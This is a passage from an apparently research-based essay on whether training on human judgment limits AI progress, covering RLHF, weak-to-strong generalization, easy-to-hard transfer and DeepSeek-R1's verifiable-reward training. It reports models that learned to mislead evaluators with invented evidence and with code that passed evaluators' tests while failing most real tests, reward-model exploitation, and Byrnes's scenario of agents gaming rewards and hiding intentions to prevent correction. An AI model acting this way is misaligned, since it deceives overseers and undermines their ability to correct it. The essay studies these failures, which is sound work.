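| Questions, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators were still putting in effort after RLHF, spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse at judging the outputs, depending on the task and reward, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

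The models' mistakes had become harder to spot. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, in one case a set of economic statistics that convinced an evaluator, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was clearer and passed 58.3%, but it failed an evaluator's first test.

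Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for being correct. These models did get more answers right, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So the models had room to improve, and the faulty reward had held them back. This is about the most direct evidence for the first step of the slowdown argument.

The study by Wen and colleagues is weaker evidence about the limits of human judgment. Both tasks had reliable answers that people had worked out without a time limit, so the evaluators' main limitation was time. Developers can pay for more of it, at least until the work gets too hard for any expert. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test how the results would change with more or less capable evaluators.

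The error rates for the question task are still worrying. With the task-specific reward, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If a developer trained the next model on judgments like these, more labels would make it worse. A developer who tracked progress by approval would see no problem, because the ratings kept improving. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks might not reveal the problem either, since the checkers can also be fooled.

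Models have since become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, most of whom had held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a test with charitable donations, the canvassers' effect compared with a control group was 6.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect was 16.6 to 26.0.

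If models get more persuasive as they improve, Leike's flat line may be too optimistic, because the same person would become a worse judge of each new model. But the study measured attitudes and donations, and people can change their minds for good reasons. Part of AI's advantage seems to have come from concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Comparing two written answers is also different from talking with a skilled persuader. The study does establish that persuasion is a powerful way for a model to win approval besides doing better work.

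### Human supervision as an information bottleneck

Some researchers have tried to prove that human judgment limits how far models trained on it can improve. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, treats supervision as a channel that carries information about the right answer from the world to the model. Some of that information gets lost because people make mistakes, have preferences that differ from the truth, and can't put everything they know into words. He argues that a model trained only through this channel will always have some error, however large the model is and however much data it sees.

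His main theorem compares two kinds of error. $R_H(f)$ is the error of a model $f$ as measured by human labels, and $R^*(f)$ is its error as measured by the truth. The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- All information about the truth comes through the human channel.
- With enough data, training finds a model with the lowest possible $R_H$.
- Every such model has a true error at least $\gamma_H$ above the best possible, and $\gamma_H$ is greater than zero.

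It follows that the trained model's true error stays at least $\gamma_H$ above the best possible, but the third assumption already contains this conclusion. The proof adds only that training reaches the outcome described in the second assumption. People disagree about whether human labels really leave such a gap for law, medicine or software, and the theorem assumes that they do.

Another version rests on a standard result, the data-processing inequality. Write $Y^*$ for the right answers, $S$ for the human signal and $\Theta$ for the trained model. If the model learns about $Y^*$ only through $S$, then

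$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information one thing carries about another. In other words, a model can't learn a distinction that never reaches it. This is correct and useful, and it is the same point as the $D/2$ limit above. But Rodriguez Dominguez counts all human-written text as part of the channel, and that text includes laboratory measurements, court records and the output of computer programs. It contains far more than any one rater knows, so the inequality doesn't put the ceiling at the level of the rater.

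He also includes random labelling noise among the causes of the permanent error, but noise that averages to zero disappears with enough data under common measures of error such as squared error. His theorem about RLHF is wrong as stated. He claims that if raters' bias varies from one policy to another, training on their ratings must lead to a worse policy than the best one. However, bias does harm only when it changes which policy is rated highest. If raters always gave exactly twice the score an answer deserves, their bias would vary with quality, but the policy they rated highest would still be the best one.

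The experiments don't support the theory either. In the main one, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 human comparisons and tested them on 300 more. The models picked the answer people preferred 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Mixing in a score from a small language model raised these figures to between 44.0% and 46.5%, and even with 16,000 comparisons none of the models beat chance. When he flipped 40% of the human labels, which should leave only a fifth of the signal, the weakest model's accuracy dropped by just one point. Reward models that had learned from the labels would have lost more accuracy. Results like these can't be used to locate the limit of human supervision.

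In tests on school mathematics problems, the reward model based on human preferences picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Combining it, with equal weight, with a check against the known answer raised this to 98.3%. Using the check alone gave 100%, which was guaranteed because it relied on the known answer.

### Whether the reward has to come from unaided people

The weakest part of the slowdown argument is the claim that the reward for open-ended work must come from people judging on their own. Rodriguez Dominguez limits his result to training in which human supervision is the only source of information about the right answer. Running a program, looking up a document or using another tool can supply information that the raters lack, and in his theory the leftover error vanishes if there is enough of it. The limits that Casper and colleagues call "fundamental"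 are likewise limits of RLHF, and developers can use other methods.

Leike made a similar point about chess, where nobody has to understand a strategy to see who won. Much open-ended work also has results that people can observe, even if they can't follow how the model produced them. A company can see whether a new drug lowered blood pressure in a trial without being able to assess the chemistry, though the result may take years and may not capture everything the company cares about.

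People can also judge work with AI help. Leike argued that a reviewer who would never find a bug in a large code base can often confirm one that another model points out, and researchers have since built many kinds of such help. Even unaided ratings may limit progress less than the argument assumes, because in some experiments strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels have outperformed that supervisor.

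However, any substitute for human ratings has to add information the raters don't have. Rodriguez Dominguez distinguishes signals that a model generates from signals that come from running code or looking things up. In his account, a model's opinions can smooth out random mistakes in human labels but may leave shared preferences and blind spots in place. Suppose an assistant learned to judge work from the same people it now helps, and picked up their taste for confident prose. Its help would make their ratings more consistent, and the next model would learn to sound even more confident.

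## The case that progress carries past human level

People who expect AI to pass human level without slowing down often appeal to momentum. AI has kept improving so far, and they see no reason for it to stop at the level of its judges. This appeal mixes three claims:

- Computing power and investment will keep growing, and algorithms will keep improving, whether or not people can judge the results.
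- Human biology marks no special point on the scale of intelligence, so progress has no reason to slow there.
- Models that learn from work people can judge will also improve at work people can't judge.

Only the claim about learning is a direct answer to the reward problem. The other two are about the resources available for AI and how capable it could eventually become, and both could be true even if training on human ratings had stopped working.

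### Growing resources and the human brain

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that progress would carry past human level by extrapolating past trends in computing power and algorithms. More computing power helps with pretraining, which doesn't need people to judge answers, so a developer whose raters could no longer tell good answers from bad could still build a better base model. But it doesn't fix a bad reward, and Gao and colleagues found that training harder to maximize one eventually made answers worse.

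Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, argued from biology that people are very unlikely to be anywhere near the upper limit of intelligence. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet people vastly outthink chimpanzees, and developers regularly make neural networks three times larger. Human brains also have severe limits on working memory, and they evolved for our ancestors' environment, not for research. Ngo therefore expected AI to become superhuman soon after reaching human level.

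This is a good reason to think that AI could become much more intelligent than people, but a weaker reason to think that today's training methods will get it there. Natural selection favoured brains that helped animals survive and reproduce, so cleverer apes could leave more descendants without anyone having to recognise a good idea. A developer who relies on human ratings has no similar measure that is independent of human judgment.

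In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed with the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI will eventually be "wildly superhuman" and probably won't meet strong technological hurdles around human level. He thought AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years.

One commenter replied that developers would face a substantial hurdle in getting systems that are highly capable in principle to reliably do what people want. The commenter thought this would probably matter commercially and could plausibly slow progress, though that was far from certain. Developers can't hand important parts of this work to systems that are capable only in principle, but the commenter saw no good reason why systems capable in practice couldn't do most of it.

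The need for human judges is one obstacle that would naturally appear near human level, though Leike's smartphone example suggests it could appear well above that level. How serious it is depends on the commenter's distinction between bringing out an ability and building one. A poor judge may be good enough if the elicitation theory is right and the model already has the ability from pretraining, but otherwise the reward has to build it.

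### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much a poor judge can bring out. They worked at OpenAI and used small models in place of human judges:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
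3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same larger model on correct answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

If the student only copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization is what happens when it does better, and Burns and colleagues measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

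Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts:

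| Task | PGR from simply training on the weak labels | Effect of the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | clear gains, especially for larger students |
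| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

The best method differed by task. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees. For chess, they used a chain of models in which each model supervised a slightly larger one. For ChatGPT answers, they first gave the student ordinary next-word training on the conversations, without the ratings. The confidence term sometimes worsened results when supervisor and student were close in size, and the chain did not improve results on ChatGPT answers.

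The ChatGPT task is the most relevant to the dispute, because developers build reward models for RLHF the same way, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only how accurately the students predicted preferences. They didn't train a chatbot against the resulting reward models, and overoptimization during that training could have made the results worse.

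The momentum argument depends on PGR rising as students get further ahead of their supervisors. Larger students did recover a larger share of the gap on the language tasks, but they recovered a smaller share in chess. Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why some tasks went so much better than others, so it's hard to predict which pattern legal advice or scientific research would follow.

Part of the difficulty is that training pushes the student to copy the supervisor, including its mistakes. With unlimited data, the student should copy the supervisor perfectly, which would make the PGR zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required knowing the correct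 answers. A developer whose judges can't tell which answers are correct would have to guess when to stop.

### Whether a human teacher would do as well

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic, partly because a small model makes different mistakes from a person. In their experiments, large models supervised by small ones were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' mistakes, and the larger the model, the less often it did so. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and are very good at predicting what people will think. A superhuman model might easily work out what a rater would approve and give that answer instead of its best one.

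The other is that GPT-4 may already have learned the hard skill in pretraining. Before any small model supervised it, it had been trained on a great deal of human-level work, probably including questions much like those in the tests. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as with fine-tuning, so their abilities weren't hard to bring out. Nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future model to train on.

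Burns and colleagues partly tested this with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from pictures without labels. These models did significantly better than AlexNet, so a skill doesn't have to appear in the pretraining data as labelled examples. But people are very good at naming objects in photos, so this doesn't show that a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge no person has.

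Some evidence suggests that the weak labels mostly point the student towards something it has already learned. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning the models on weak labels made the right answer easier to read, raising the classifier's accuracy from 72% to 78%, even though many of the labels were wrong. Full fine-tuning on correct answers gave 82%.

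Theorists have since studied how this might work. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified network that learns from a weaker one. It assumes that the stronger network gained the relevant knowledge in pretraining, so it explains only how a weak teacher could bring out existing knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a limit on the student's performance, under which the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the noise in the supervisor's labels. This plateau resembles the one the slowdown argument predicts, although it can be well above the supervisor's own level.

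The ceiling for PGR is a model trained on correct answers, so a PGR of 1 means only that the weak teacher did as well as a perfect one would have. For progress to continue, that ceiling has to rise too. More pretraining can raise it without anyone judging the work, and growing computing power helps the case for continued progress most here. But if some abilities come only from reinforcement learning, bringing out what pretraining supplied won't be enough.

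### Better methods in 2026

By 2026, researchers had found ways to recover much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict, from the weak teacher's internal activity, whether each of its labels is correct. The student learns from labels selected using these predictions, and the paper describes the result as "near-lossless". The gains compound when each student teaches the next. Developers can't read a human rater's internal activity in the same way, so applying this to people would require some other sign of when to trust them, such as their confidence or how often they agree.

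Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on the task of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which cost about $18,000.

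Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68. Another trained the student partly to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two answers swapped places, and reached 0.93. This helps if the student's mistakes come from inconsistency, but a student that consistently preferred the wrong answer would also give the same verdict after the swap.

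The score of 0.97 is less encouraging for work that nobody can judge, because the agents indirectly used the correct labels to find a method that works without them. The agents never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared the predictions with the labels and returned a PGR. They also took shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it didn't need the weak teacher.

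Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough, having tried only one simple way to do it. Until someone gets a clear gain at that scale, the small-model results are weak evidence about the systems that companies sell.

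### Averaging out individual mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it learns from when its training involves no reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Three models learned from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They saw only the moves and results, not the players' ratings or the rules.

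A model that reproduces the players' habits exactly can't beat the best of them. If it learns from $k$ players equally, it plays like a random mixture of them, and its average reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is player $i$'s play and $\bar f$ is the mixture. The model can do better if it favors the most common move, and developers control how strongly it does so with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the chance of each move is proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model originally gave it.

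Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it plays that move 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. If the other 60% of players all make the same mistake instead, the model plays the best move only 31% of the time at 0.5 and almost never near zero. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, so mistakes that differ from player to player become rarer and mistakes that most players share become more common.

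At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players up to 1500 didn't get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 games were less varied, though they could measure this only in positions that came up often.

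Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the models were avoiding blunders. Even so, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 tended to lose to the weakest Stockfish setting in the tests. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results are not evidence that a model can find new solutions a human expert couldn't.

A reward model that learns from thousands of raters benefits from the same kind of averaging, so it could become a better judge than any single rater. But it would still learn the mistakes that most raters share.

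### From easy problems to hard ones

Another approach is to use human judgment only where it is reliable. People grade the problems they understand, and the developer relies on the model to generalize from these to harder ones (easy-to-hard generalization). The labels on the easy problems can then be accurate, unlike the weak supervisor's labels in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. They used worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, and gave the models only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

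A 34-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the easy solutions solved 32.2% of a test set covering all five levels, close to the 35.4% it solved when trained on solutions from every level. Sun and colleagues then trained a second model on the easy problems to grade each step of a solution. They expected grading to carry over to hard problems better than solving does, because grading is usually easier. With the grader helping to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%.

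The grader also served as the reward for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of the problems, compared with 31.4% when trained on worked solutions from all five levels. Reinforcement learning on correct final answers from all five levels also did worse than the grader. So for this model, a grader trained only on easy problems was more useful than correct answers to the hard ones.

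This is some of the best evidence for the transfer claim, but it covers only a small increase in difficulty. Levels 4 and 5 are harder versions of the same kind of problem, and people know the answers. The base models' pretraining data also included a great deal of mathematics. Going from level 3 to level 5 is quite different from going from problems that mathematicians can solve to ones they can't.

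Later work found that the gap in difficulty between training and test questions matters a great deal. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well models did on them rather than on human judgment. Across model families and sizes, training on easy questions helped less and less as the test questions got harder, and training on hard questions helped less with much easier ones.

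In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on level 1 mathematics problems solved 97.5% of level 1 test problems but only 32.5% of those at level 5. Level 5 problems are harder for any model, so the drop alone doesn't show that transfer failed. Models trained on levels 4 and 5 did better at every level than models trained on levels 1 to 3, which is better evidence that transfer from easy problems is limited. A developer who left out the hard problems for lack of reliable answers would have trained a weaker model.

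Both of these papers tested models that solve problems, so graders might still transfer further, as Sun and colleagues expected. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested graders directly, training reward models on one kind of example and testing them on another in 69 combinations. A reward model trained on easy visual puzzles picked the right answer to much harder ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One trained to judge Python programming was right about American history 84% of the time.

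These scores were misleading. Clymer and colleagues wrote test cases to find out what the reward models had learned, and many had learned to prefer answers that resembled ordinary internet text. One type of test included an instruction to answer normally, even though ignoring the instruction would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the answer that ignored it, as if a person who wanted the money had written it. Methods that read the reward models' internal activity did better on average, but on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations they did about as well as guessing, or worse.

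On most everyday examples, a good answer also resembles good human writing, so the labels fit equally well whether the grader rewards quality or resemblance to human writing. These two rules are likely to disagree more often on superhuman work, which nobody has written before. A developer would then need an independent way to tell whether the grader was still right.

Transfer can also fail when the difficulty stays the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested transfer to harder problems and to problems that present the same procedure in a different form. Training on easy problems helped with harder ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. But training on one form gave almost no benefit on another, and sometimes made the model worse. A model might therefore learn to handle much longer programs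 without improving at the same kind of task described in ordinary language.

If transfer weakens with distance, developers could try to cover the distance in small steps, as Burns and colleagues did in chess. Each new model would grade slightly harder problems for the next. People could check the early steps, but later steps would depend on grades nobody had checked, and any consistent mistake would pass from model to model.

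Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied when reinforcement learning still works with poor rewards, testing it with very little data, noisy rewards, and rewards the model generated for itself. Some models improved in these settings and others only memorized their training problems. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had failed in all three settings succeeded in all three after more pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. The worked examples were necessary, and the extra pretraining strengthened their effect.

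Rahman and colleagues found that in the models that learned, the reward kept rising for a long time during training, and performance on new problems rose with it. In the models that memorized, the reward reached its maximum quickly. A developer can watch for this quick rise as a warning sign without knowing the right answers.

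## Rewards computed by programs, and how they changed the question

In late 2024, developers began training language models at large scale on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known result, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These "reasoning models" write out long reasoning before they answer, but the program scores only the answer. Because the hard problems come with answers too, developers can train on them directly instead of hoping that skill will carry over from easy ones.

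### One training update

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO does without that network. It scores a group of answers to the same question, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation to get each answer's advantage, $A$. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, the advantages are

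$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a group of eight, that means:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success more strongly on a question the model usually gets wrong than on an easy one.

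To update the model, the software maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $r$ is the answer's probability now divided by its probability before the update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as probable as before earns nothing extra, so no single batch of answers changes the model too much. The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in RLHF.

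The model learns nothing from a group with no right answers, because every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this an "optimization dead zone". The hardest questions are the most likely to fall into it. If the model solves a question with probability $q$, a group of $n$ answers has no right one with probability $(1-q)^n$. With groups of 16, 85% have no right answer if the model solves the question once in 100 tries, and 99.8% have none if it solves it once in 10,000. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game had a winner, but a language model has to get some answers right before this method can improve it.

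### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest demonstration was R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained base model, without human examples of reasoning, which it suspected would limit what the model tried. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the working and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out reward models because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

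On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor, when it answered each problem 16 times and gave the most common answer. It also started writing much longer answers, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again.

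Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need about 44 years of full-time work, and many answers ran to thousands of words.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek added demonstrations, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning to make R1, the model it released for general use.

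### Which tasks a program can check

The slowdown argument assumes that people judge the work, or that a reward model imitates their judgments. R1-Zero was trained without either, using rewards computed by programs. A model trained this way can keep improving after its reasoning becomes too hard for any rater to follow, as long as someone can supply hard problems with reliable checks. That person doesn't always have to solve the problems first. Anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, and tests for a program can be much easier to write than the program.

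The dispute therefore moved from what people can judge to what programs can check. Jason Wei's "verifier's law" sums up the new position, which is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. DeepSeek similarly expected machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, "regardless of its complexity for humans", but warned that progress might stall on tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

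R1's own training shows how unevenly such rewards help. DeepSeek published scores from each stage, including scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests:

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 59.0% → 74.0% | 50.1% → 55.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 78.1% → 79.8% | 62.1% → 87.6% |

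In the first of these stages, programs checked the answers, and the model gained 15 points in mathematics but fewer than 6 on general requests. The large gain on general requests came in the second stage, when DeepSeek added reward models, one of them trained on another AI system's preferences. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training on their rewards, the model exploited their errors.

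An automatic check isn't enough if it runs too slowly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved little over its predecessor on such tasks.

### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a way past these limits in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly by acting in the world and learning from what happens. The rewards would come from "grounded signals", which are measurements such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. They suggested that pursuing even one such signal well enough might produce broad intelligence, since a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills.

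Rewarding a single signal wouldn't produce an assistant that does what users ask, so Silver and Sutton suggested a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit each request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied users said they were, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

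Steven Byrnes, who works on keeping this kind of AI under control, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that agents could become superhuman by learning from experience, but argues that the measurements used as rewards may not match what people want. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. Developers now deal with such failures by switching the system off and correcting the reward. Byrnes expects this to work, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, until an agent can plan well enough to hide its intentions and prevent the correction.

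His objection concerns safety, but it also applies to the slowdown. Step counts could keep rising long after the user's fitness had stopped improving, so an agent might get better at producing good measurements without becoming more useful. Silver and Sutton rely on the user's satisfaction to correct this, which makes a person the judge again. If the user can't tell good fitness advice from bad, satisfaction may rise for the wrong reasons, as approval did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Measurements of the world help most when they are close to the actual goal and arrive quickly.

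### Whether the training adds ability

Even where the check is perfect, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning builds new abilities or, as the elicitation theory suggests, mostly draws out ones the model gained in pretraining. DeepSeek's base model had trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek thought this had enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

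One test is to give the model many tries. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of tries and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Pass@1 over the two problems rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model looks much better on an ordinary test, yet there is a problem it can no longer solve. (The figures are invented.)

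Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

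A model with hundreds of tries might guess some numerical answers, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a small model that learned from R1's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of tries. They concluded that a stronger teacher can add ability even where reinforcement learning doesn't.

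*DeepSeekMath* reported a similar result in 2024. Across repeated attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but it didn't increase the share of problems the model could solve at least once.

Later experiments added support for the view that this training mostly draws on what a model already knows. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematics from very few training problems. A handful of problems can't teach much mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from what the model already knew.

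### Replies from longer and better-aimed training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256, the chance of solving a problem within 256 tries, doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model gets a problem right once in eight tries, and that reflects its true success rate, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and may make it worse at other problems. Most of standard training goes to problems like this. When they extended a 7-billion-parameter model's training from 5 passes through the data to 20, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

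They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 tries. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, which hid the gain. When they trained only on problems that the model got wrong all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from those problems under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and skipped the subtraction. Training then lowered the probability of those wrong answers and left more for answers the model hadn't yet produced.

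This is weak evidence of new ability. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so some of the "new" solutions may only have been rare before. A training method that Chen and colleagues built on these findings raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On their other three benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

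Longer training also seems to help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. After the model appeared to have stopped improving, 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, with formatting errors discounted. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), prolonged training improved the results of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Higher scores alone don't settle the dispute, though, because Yue and colleagues' models also scored higher when given one try.

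Cai and colleagues found a way out of the dead zone. In each round, they picked 10 problems that the model needed just over 32 tries to solve and 10 just beyond what it could solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these problems before resuming reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base model's across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This helps a developer who can learn from someone else's better model. The developer of the best model would need people to write the solutions, or some other source of help.

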